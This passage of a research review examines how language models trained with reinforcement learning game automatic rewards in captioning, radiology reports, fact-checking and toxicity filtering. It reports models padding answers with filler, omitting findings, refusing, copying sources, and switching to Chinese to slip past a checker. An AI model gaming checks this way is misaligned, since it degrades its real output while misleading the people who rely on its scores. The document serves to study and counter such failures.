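| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
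| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Training with CapRL led to padding. Captions became three times as long because an extra sentence might contain the answer to a question and the reward has no length penalty. The CaptionQA score rose by 12.6 points, while the CapArena score fell by 16.6. DCScore also rose, which suggests that the longer captions were no less accurate overall, but it combines correctness with completeness, so a gain in completeness could hide a loss in correctness.

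The pointing rule prevents a different kind of padding by counting a statement towards precision only if it is about something a person could point to in the picture. Without the rule, a model describing three stone blocks wrote at length about serenity, balance and the beauty of nature. Such remarks are hard to call false, so they raise precision. If eight of a caption's ten statements are correct, its precision is 0.8, and adding ten remarks that the judge accepts would raise it to 0.9. The captions produced without the rule were much longer than the original model's but answered fewer questions.

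Removing precision from the reward produced the result closest to displacement. Nothing in the reward then checked the caption against the picture, and DCScore fell from the original model's 43.3 to 41.2, while CapArena improved by 20 points. DCScore probably fell because the captions contained more false statements, but Ye and colleagues did not count these separately.

BalCapRL gives no reward for writing quality if a caption is less than half or more than twice the reference's length. Without these limits, the average length fell to 81 and DCScore to 39.0. An upper limit alone did not help, and the average length was still 80.

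### What CheXbert and RadGraph check

In a chest X-ray report, leaving out a finding can be as harmful as inventing one. Two common automatic checkers compare a generated report with the one a radiologist wrote.

CheXbert is a language model that turns a report into 14 fixed labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and support devices such as pacemakers. Researchers use F1 to compare the labels from a generated report with those from the reference report. *Micro* F1 pools all the labels, so common findings affect the score most, while *macro* F1 gives each label the same weight.

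These labels omit most of a report's detail about a finding. In one example from *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026), a model reported a consolidation (a dense, filled area of lung) in the left lower lobe when it was in the right lung. The label is "consolidation" for either location. In another example, the model described a mildly enlarged heart as moderately enlarged, which does not change the label either.

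RadGraph covers more of the text. It extracts entities, such as body parts and abnormalities, and the relations between them, such as where each abnormality is. RadGraph F1 measures how much these overlap with the entities and relations in the radiologist's report, so it can detect a finding placed on the wrong side. Like CheXbert, it counts a real abnormality in the generated report as an error if the radiologist did not mention it.

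### Training on RadGraph alone

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same report-writing model, RadVLM, on four rewards. BERTScore compares the whole report with the radiologist's by meaning, and GLEU compares them by counting the short word sequences they share. RadCliQ, for which lower scores are better, is a weighted combination of RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity, BERTScore and BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences.

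| Reward | RadGraph | CheXbert micro | CheXbert macro | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GREEN | RadCliQ | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 48.8 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 59.2 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 61.6 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
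| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Training on the RadGraph reward raised RadGraph F1 by only 1.1 points and worsened every other score, and the reports shrank to less than half their original length. The other three rewards each raised RadGraph F1 by more. This may be partly because the RadGraph reward used a stricter version of RadGraph F1, which gives no credit for partial matches, while the table uses a more lenient one.

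Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but in the terms used here it is mainly omission. CheXbert macro F1 fell by 40% and micro F1 by 30%, which suggests that accuracy fell more on rare findings than on common ones. Reports this short have little room for rare findings. They may also contain new false statements, but the scores cannot distinguish a missing finding from a wrong one. The table therefore provides no evidence of displacement and cannot rule it out.

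It is not obvious why this reward favours short reports, since F1 includes recall and a missing entity should lower the score. The reason may be that most chest X-ray reports share a few standard statements, such as that there is no collapsed lung, so a model that often gets the details wrong may score best by giving only these.

### Rewarding location or findings alone

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) applies rewards to the reasoning that comes before the report. The model draws boxes around regions of the chest and describes what is in each, then writes the report from these notes.

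A spatial reward measures how well each box matches the correct one, by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. A factual reward uses RadGraph F1 to compare the description of each region with the correct description. When Musinguzi and colleagues trained on only one of these, the model neglected the other:

- With the spatial reward alone, the boxes were accurate but the model repeated the same findings for different regions. Nothing in this reward depends on the descriptions, so repeating one costs nothing.
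- With the factual reward alone, the findings were correct but the model attached them to the wrong regions. This model scored lower than one trained with no reward at all.

The duplicated findings are partly padding, because they fill in the required description without examining the region. They may also be false if a finding from one region does not apply to another. The misplaced findings come closer to displacement than anything in the RadGraph experiment, because the errors are in something the reward did not measure and the model did worse with the reward than without it. To confirm displacement, we would need the number of misplaced findings before and after training, not just a lower overall score.

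Adding the two rewards together would let a model earn credit for a correct finding in the wrong place. Musinguzi and colleagues therefore count the factual reward only if the overlap between the boxes is above 0.25. If a description scores 0.8 but its box overlap is only 0.2, simple addition gives a reward of 1.0, while the conditional version gives 0.2. The model trained this way reached a RadGraph F1 of 27.9 on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, compared with 25.7 for the RadVLM model trained on RadCliQ. Its BERTScore was lower, at 56.3 compared with 59.0. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the condition.

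### Why some rewards improved every score

Training on RadCliQ, BERTScore or GLEU improved all seven scores in the experiment by Gundersen and colleagues. The results likely differ from RadGraph's because these scores apply to the whole report. Medical knowledge cannot explain the difference, since GLEU only matches sequences of words. A model cannot easily raise a whole-report score by omission or padding, because leaving out a sentence loses the words that would have matched, and adding an irrelevant one lowers the fraction of its words that match.

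The results for RadCliQ support this explanation. RadGraph F1, one of its components, rose to 25.8 as part of the combination but only to 20.1 as the sole reward. RadGraph F1 was evidently useful once other components penalized very short reports. The RadCliQ reports were still 17% shorter than the original ones, and their macro F1 was slightly lower than with BERTScore or GLEU, so some rare findings may have been lost along with the excess words.

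Guo and colleagues obtained a similar result with BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words. Training on this reward raised precision from 0.526 to 0.569 and recall from 0.431 to 0.455 on the 14 CheXpert labels, the same categories that CheXbert uses. The model probably did not improve just by leaving out doubtful findings, which should have lowered recall, or by listing more diagnoses, which should have lowered precision. RadGraph F1 also rose, from 0.220 to 0.246, but this is weaker evidence because they used that score to help choose which version of the model to keep.

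The agreement among the seven scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because RadCliQ contains two of the others and all seven compare the report with the same text by a radiologist. The most independent is GREEN, which uses a language model to identify matching findings and clinically significant errors. Gundersen and colleagues warn that longer reports tend to get higher GREEN scores, which may explain why the models trained on BERTScore and GLEU did better on it than the one trained on RadCliQ. Length cannot explain why those two models improved on the original, however, because their reports were almost exactly as long as the original's.

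Comparing whole texts does not always protect against false statements. In the MOCHa experiment, BERTScore was the adequacy reward, and training on it alone made listed hallucinations more common. The reference texts may explain the difference. People can describe an everyday photograph in many ways, so a caption with an invented object may still closely resemble one of the human captions. Radiologists describe a narrower range of things in more standard language, so a wrong finding is more likely to replace words that would have matched the reference report.

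None of these rewards can detect an abnormality that is visible in the X-ray but absent from the radiologist's report, and the scores in the table do not measure how often the trained models miss or misdescribe one. To measure that, radiologists would have to examine the images again and compare them with the reports the models wrote before and after training.

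## Fact-checkers used as a training reward

Developers can compare a generated X-ray report with a radiologist's, but most questions that need a long factual answer have no reference text. For these, automatic fact-checkers check the answer's claims against a source. When developers use such checkers as training rewards, models often write less, refuse, copy the source or add true but off-topic remarks. There is much less evidence that false statements move to where the checker cannot detect them.

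### How a factuality reward works

VeriScore, a common fact-checker for long answers, works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short claims that a search could confirm.
2. A program searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

If S of the T claims have support, the answer's precision is S/T. One safe fact earns the same perfect precision as 50 correct ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model trained only on factuality learned to write much shorter answers. Their own reward, which later work calls FactGRPO, therefore has three terms:

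reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × preference

The preference term is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count. Chen and colleagues added the preference term because a model can also earn reward with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

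The claim counts do not reflect importance or relevance, so a song title has the same weight as a person's profession. A claim that the first step skips does not affect the counts, whether it is true or false. If the search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore treats it like a false one.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured some of these gaps. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims. Where their labels matched, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore therefore seems to accept few false claims and to err more often by rejecting true ones. The choice of source also matters, since Wikipedia articles about the people in question supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

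### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including FactGRPO, on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They use *filler* to mean true claims that do not address the prompt. When they asked one FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward.

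Suppose a biography makes ten claims, five of them supported. The first term is 5/11, or about 0.45. Adding ten true claims about gardening raises it to 15/21, or about 0.71. In the released settings, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so an irrelevant answer loses at most 0.1 through the preference term. Across the biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

The table compares the methods on 490 biographies and on 248 other fact-seeking prompts from the Alpaca-Fact set. It gives the average number of supported claims per response and the precision, each followed by its value when only relevant claims count as supported.

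| Method | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 → 10.6 | 35.1% → 28.3% | 19.9 → 15.9 | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 → 9.7 | 33.8% → 29.4% | 18.2 → 14.5 | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 → 10.4 | 34.3% → 28.4% | 18.1 → 14.4 | 59.8% → 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 → 10.0 | 28.1% → 23.7% | 20.8 → 16.9 | 58.2% → 47.1% |
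| FactGRPO | 10.1 → 9.0 | 34.2% → 30.1% | 17.6 → 13.2 | 62.4% → 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 → 0.4 | 37.4% → 37.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 10.1% → 9.7% |

For every method that answered at length, about two fifths of the 490 biographies (178 to 223) contained filler. FAITH avoided filler because its biographies averaged three words.

The model was already writing most of this filler before training. The drop in supported claims shows that the untrained model wrote about 1.4 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.1 after FactGRPO training. On Alpaca-Fact, filler rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4 claims per response. These figures are upper bounds, because the two annotators confirmed only 55% of the claims that a language model had marked as irrelevant.

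Filler clearly increases the reward, but this experiment may have been too short for the model to learn to exploit that. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and the average reward hardly changed. Biography precision rose by about one percentage point, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

Wrong answers became more common on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The untrained model declined to answer 81% of 1,000 questions and got 15% wrong. After FactGRPO training, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong. The error rate was already 53% after an earlier stage in which the model imitated example answers, so the reward did not cause the increase. Selection by the checker may have contributed, because Chen and colleagues chose those examples for high VeriScore precision. But learning to give long, reasoned answers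 might have had the same effect, and the study has no control that separates the two.

One possible remedy for padding is to stop counting all claims equally. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, weights claims by semantic density to make the reward less sensitive to redundancy. That may help with repetition, but it may not help with new facts about the wrong subject, because they aren't redundant.

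### Rewards that favour refusing or saying less

KnowRL combines three rewards, for format, a correct final answer and factual reasoning. On free-form prompts, such as a request for a biography, the factual reward gives no signal because it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and these prompts come without one. The format reward doesn't distinguish between responses either, because the model never writes the expected tags and every response gets the same penalty. Only a language model's verdict on the answer still varies between responses.

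KnowRL's biographies contained about 18.5 unsupported claims each, compared with 15.6 for the untrained model. The number had already risen to 19.3 after the model learned to imitate examples, before any training on the reward, so the increase doesn't show that the reward displaced errors.

Even on short questions, the reward can favour refusing to answer. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. This exceeds 1 only if p is above two thirds, so refusing earns more on harder questions. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least about 97% of questions. In a fifth run, which combined a lower learning rate with initial training on examples, it refused about 0.2%.

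The model that KnowRL's developers released also refuses often. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, counter this by also rewarding the facts an answer includes. For each question, they sample eight answers from the original model, extract the claims and keep those that Wikipedia supports as a checklist of what the model can say correctly. During training, one part of the reward measures how much of the checklist an answer covers and how accurately, and another estimates the truth of all its claims. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers. Recall is measured against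 a target of 32 supported facts.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Rewarding truth alone led to omissions, much as rewarding fidelity alone did in image captions. Combining the rewards improved both precision and recall, although precision rose less than half as much as it did with truth alone. The checklist can only include facts that the original model mentions, so this method mainly helps a model express what it already knows.

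### A medical checker that was too easy to please

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the medical literature before answering questions. A checker labelled each claim in the answer as supported by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them or neither. These labels count as 1, −1.5 and 0, each multiplied by the checker's confidence, and their average φ adjusts a reward for correctness:

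reward = correctness × (1 + φ) + format penalty

At full confidence, an answer with three supported claims and one contradicted claim has a φ of 0.375, while an answer with a single supported claim has a φ of 1. A model that is unsure of one claim can therefore get a higher φ by making fewer claims.

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the model found three shortcuts:

- Answers shrank from 394 characters to 130. A penalty for very short answers brought the length back to 216.
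- The model stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A small bonus for searching fixed this, but answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
- After Ji and colleagues limited the number of searches and checks, 64.4% of answers were in Chinese, although the training data were in English and the checker expected English. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

Ji and colleagues conclude that each countermeasure exposed the next shortcut. However, their training curves show all three changes in a run without countermeasures, so the later shortcuts may have developed anyway.

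They also trained the model with a smaller checker, a locally run classifier trained on clinical text. It labelled 54% of claims as supported, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini, and did not lead to the shortcuts. Measured against physicians' answers, the resulting model's BERTScore was 0.600, compared with 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained model scored 0.538, so training raised the score by 12%.

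That gain is poor evidence that the classifier judges claims well. A third checker labelled over 97% of claims as neither supported nor contradicted, so it gave the model almost nothing to learn from, yet the model trained with it had a BERTScore of 0.599. Ji and colleagues attribute that result to the checking procedure, which they say taught the model to produce answers in the required format. They trained each version once and acknowledge that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 may be noise.

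The switch to Chinese comes closest to moving errors out of the checker's coverage. Ji and colleagues measured the change of language but not the number of false claims in the Chinese answers, so whether errors moved there is unconfirmed.

### Checking facts by counting words in Wikipedia

*Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models make poor checkers of other language models because the two share blind spots. Models recall a fact less reliably when its subject and object rarely appear together in their training text. A checker with similar knowledge will be least reliable on the same rare facts, where the trained model most needs correction.

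Their alternative, CorVer, uses a small model only to extract a subject and an object from each sentence. It then counts how often the main words of both occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in Wikipedia. A count of 0 gives the sentence a reward of −0.3, 1 to 4 gives −0.1, 5 to 19 gives 0, and 20 or more gives 0.1. A separate, larger reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

CorVer improved accuracy for all six models on all five question sets. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA's quiz questions rose from 71.9% to 76.5%. After the same training without the word counts, its accuracy was 71.3%.

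The word counts also miss some errors. Fan and colleagues labelled 700 sentences by hand and found that 19% of those with the highest reward were false. Two names can often appear together without having the relation that the sentence states. CorVer also checks only one claim per sentence. One model wrote that "the team", meaning the Philadelphia Flyers, had beaten the Buffalo Sabres in game five on May 19, 1975. The deciding game was game six, on May 27, but the sentence earned the top reward because "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres" often appear close together in Wikipedia.

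The evidence on shared blind spots is mixed. GPT-4o-mini accepted 25 of 152 false sentences whose subject and object never appeared together, so it caught most of the errors that CorVer penalized. CorVer helped least with rare subjects for OLMo-2-13B, one of the two models that Fan and colleagues examined. That model gained 3.7 points on questions about the least-viewed quarter of subjects and 9.0 on the most-viewed quarter.

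Checking more claims did not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues tried a version that counted every subject–object pair in a sentence and based the reward on the lowest count. Every additional claim added another chance of a penalty, so responses shrank from about 150 tokens to 40. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, from 62.2% to 57.3%.

They labelled the sentences only once, rather than before and after training, so we cannot tell whether false statements with familiar pairs of names became more common.

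### Copying, and errors in what the model writes itself

Some systems give the model passages to answer from and reward the share of its sentences that the passages support. Copying is then the easiest way to do well. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express this as

reward = a + ρ(c − a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and c and a are the fractions of copied and self-written sentences that have support. If c is 95% and a is 80%, copying half the sentences gives 87.5% and copying all of them gives 95%, although the model's own writing has not improved.

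Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and then tried two common defences. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need detailed answers. A sentence is empty if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
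| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

Each defence limited copying but made empty sentences and refusals more common. However, false statements do not seem to have moved into the sentences the model wrote itself. Across four models and five sets of questions, every method that Pham and colleagues tested lowered the median error rate in those sentences, according to a held-out checker.

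Their remedy rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it and it adds something beyond what the question says. Training also compares individual sentences rather than whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for a good one beside it. At the median, the error rate in self-written sentences fell by 38%, and answers contained 46% more self-written sentences that the passages supported. Copying, empty sentences and refusals did not rise beyond a set margin in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The reward still checks sentences only against the passages, so it would accept a false statement that the model restates from them in its own words.

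## Word lists and toxicity classifiers in content moderation

Whether a remark is abusive depends on who makes it, to whom and in what setting. People often disagree, and they can't consult a source to settle the question, as a fact-checker can with a claim. Platforms and AI developers still need automatic checks, because nobody can read all the text that users post or that models learn from. They usually use lists of banned words and classifiers that score *toxicity*, a loose term for insults, threats, profanity and hate speech. Researchers have found that language models and people adapt differently to these checkers.

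### How a word list decides

A word-list filter blocks any text that contains a listed word, regardless of what the text means. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, point out that a ban on "kill" also blocks a discussion of killing cancer cells, and that a small change to a banned word can get it past the filter.

A word list also misses any insult made of ordinary words. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites abusive messages using a word list and a classifier. Given a message demanding that someone describe her breasts, the system replaced the slang word for breasts with the standard one and left the demand unchanged.

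### How Perspective decides

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1, using a model trained on comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They note that the labelling instructions were looser than this definition, since rudeness alone was enough for a comment to count as toxic.

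A toxicity classifier's score measures its confidence that a text is toxic, not how bad the insult is. Researchers usually choose a cut-off, such as 0.5, and treat everything above it as toxic.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective systematically misses implied hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to understand. It also scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or the rest of the conversation, so it flags replies that argue against hate and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. It overrates the toxicity of African-American English, and in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Coverage also varies between languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English.

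New slurs and coded terms keep appearing, so classifiers need retraining. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, which made results from different years hard to compare. Researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

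Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and is offering no help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it. Some of Perspective's gaps will persist in Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, because it was trained on data that Jigsaw released.

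In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. If a developer uses the same classifier for both, implied insults that it misses stay in the training data and go undetected in the model's output. Only human raters or a different classifier can then show whether such insults have become more common.

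### Three ways to lower a toxicity score

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used human raters. They worked at DeepMind with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and compared three methods:

- *Filtering the training data.* They scored every training document with Perspective and trained new models only on those below a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents.
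- *Filtering the output.* The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping when one scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier. If none did, the program kept the one with the lowest score.
- *Steering.* While the model wrote, a method called PPLM adjusted its internal activations towards text that a small classifier considered less toxic.

The models continued each opening in RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. The table shows the percentage of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

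| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training filter (0.05) | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Human raters confirmed that the models had improved. At least three people judged each of 300 continuations per method, and they generally rated the methods with lower Perspective scores as less toxic. This is some evidence against displacement, because people can recognise implied insults that Perspective misses, and their ratings should have stayed high if the models had switched to such insults on a large scale. A small rise in these insults could still have gone unnoticed. Welbl and colleagues chose many continuations with high Perspective scores, and although they weighted the ratings to correct for this, the raters saw relatively few of the low-scoring texts in which missed insults would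 be found.

The raters disagreed with Perspective mainly about the texts it still flagged. After the strongest interventions, most continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic were harmless. Among continuations from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of those that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen even if the classifier has not become any worse. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. The share of flagged texts that are false alarms is then about 8% if 20% of a model's texts are toxic, but about 69% if only 1% are. Once real toxicity is rare, a model lowers its score further mostly by avoiding harmless text that the classifier flags, just as a captioning model could improve its score by not mentioning the colour orange.

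### The cost to text about and by minorities

The models did get worse at predicting some of this harmless text. Welbl and colleagues measured *loss*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Before filtering, the model's losses on sentences about female and male actors were almost equal, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised both losses, but the increase was larger for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

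*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in GPT-2. Its measure was *perplexity*, which is also higher when a model predicts a text less well. With PPLM, perplexity became 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

Stronger steering widened the gap. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of another steering method, GeDi. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

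Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the original and altered models. Every method reduced toxicity, but the altered models wrote worse continuations when the prompt was in African-American English, and tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so the names of these groups often appear in comments correctly labelled as toxic. A classifier can therefore learn to treat these names as signs of toxicity, and a model optimized against the classifier learns to avoid them.

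The models avoid insults partly by omission, writing less, or less well, about the people who are often insulted. A toxicity score cannot reveal this loss, because a text about something else scores just as well. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports a simpler form of omission, in which outputs became shorter on average after detoxification training and some were empty.

Loss can hide omission too. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that, for a text of n tokens, the filter cannot raise the loss per token by more than

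−ln(ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about female actors would add at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.046, to the loss on a 100-token text. The topic would almost disappear from the output, but the loss would hardly change. A small gap in loss therefore does not rule out bias, although a large gap is good evidence of it.

Perspective also exaggerated the toxicity that remained in continuations of tweets in African-American English. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the filtered model with tweets, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% in white-aligned English. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each dialect, found no clear difference.

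### Whether implied toxicity rises

Neither of the 2021 studies counted implied insults separately. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) came closer by scoring the same outputs with two classifiers. Detoxify was trained mostly on explicit abuse, while ToxiGen-RoBERTa was trained to detect stereotypes and other implied toxicity. None of the methods tested in the paper used ToxiGen-RoBERTa.

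They applied five methods to Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model. One removed training documents that contained banned words, and another removed those that Detoxify flagged. DPO trained the model on human preferences between pairs of outputs. RAD used a reward model to steer the choice of each token. IF-Guide, their own method, estimated which tokens in the training data contributed most to toxic output and trained the model to make those tokens less probable.

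The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs counted as toxic. The figures in brackets are the relative decreases.

| Method | Explicit (Detoxify) | Implied (ToxiGen-RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Word filter | 44.8% (24%) | 45.5% (19%) |
| Detoxify filter | 35.7% (40%) | 41.0% (27%) |
| DPO | 43.3% (27%) | 40.6% (28%) |
| RAD | 13.8% (77%) | 27.8% (51%) |
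| IF-Guide | 6.5% (89%) | 23.0% (59%) |

Implied toxicity fell with every method, so the totals show no displacement. But it usually fell less than explicit toxicity, so it made up a larger share of the remaining toxicity. With DPO, the two fell almost equally. This may be because DPO learned from the preferences of people, who can take implied insults into account.

Purely implied insults could still have become more common. ToxiGen-RoBERTa probably flags many explicit insults as well, so its total could fall because those disappeared. With RAD, at least 14% of prompts led to an output that ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged and to none that Detoxify flagged. Without any intervention, that share could have been anywhere from zero to 41%. Counting the outputs that only ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged, before and after each intervention, would show whether implied insults declined.

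Surana and colleagues tested a steering method called DExperts on GPT-2. It raises the probability of tokens that are likely under a model trained on harmless comments and lowers the probability of those that are likely under a model trained on toxic ones. They counted an output as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5. By that measure, all the outputs were safe on ordinary prompts and 98.5% were safe on prompts designed to elicit implied hate, but an implied insult that Perspective missed would also count as safe. They also tested only the steered model on the implied-hate prompts. The 1.5-point difference is therefore weak evidence of whether steering made implied hate more or less common.

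*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did find a rise in implicit bias, but after general alignment training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. The study compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. Some prompts asked directly whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as that "black" is related to "revolver". Others asked it to match "black" and "white" with items such as a wallet and a revolver. After alignment, biased answers to the direct questions fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the matching task, where an unbiased model would score about 50%, they rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

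Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model tended to interpret "black" and "white" as colours in the matching task. They think its safeguards are not triggered because it does not treat the question as one about race. When they altered the activations of a smaller Llama 3 model so that it interpreted the words as races, the share of biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The same finding makes the result harder to interpret, because if the model interprets "black" as a colour, some of the 91.4% may reflect associations with the colour rather than with Black people. When the prompts used names that suggest a person's race, only 38.5% of the aligned model's matches were biased. The experiment shows that training can improve direct answers while indirect ones get worse, but not that a toxicity classifier would have this effect or that the model became more prejudiced about people.

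### Instagram users and restricted tags

The evidence that people adapt to a word list is clearer. Instagram blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. In 2016, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech published a study of 2.5 million posts from Instagram's pro-eating-disorder community, made between 2011 and 2014. They identified altered versions of the restricted tags, tracked their use over time and compared posts that used them with other posts.

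Users had adopted altered spellings that Instagram's tag restrictions did not cover, and the spellings became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in groups that used these spellings. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with the altered tags were also more severe, mentioning self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

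The restrictions very probably caused much of the growth in altered tags, but it is less certain that they made the content worse. The most committed members may have been the ones who learned the new tags, in which case the restrictions separated their posts from the rest without changing what they wrote. This could also explain the higher participation.

Altered spellings can also serve purposes other than evasion. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that spelling variation grew more frequent over time. They describe such variation as a way to build solidarity and set a group apart from outsiders, so some of the growth might have occurred without any restrictions. A similar community whose tags remained open would have been a useful control.

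Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help, or offering terms related to recovery in the search box. These measures depend less on a complete list because they give users less reason to look for another spelling.

### Why a trained model differs from a person evading a ban

After Instagram restricted a tag, its users still wanted to find one another. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself, so penalizing insults with a classifier makes the model less likely to write them.

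Users also knew about the restrictions and could learn new spellings from each other, whereas a model in reinforcement learning can be rewarded only for outputs it produces. If it never writes a particular disguised insult during training, the reward cannot make that insult more common. People also joined and left the Instagram community, which could shift its average behaviour even if no individual changed.

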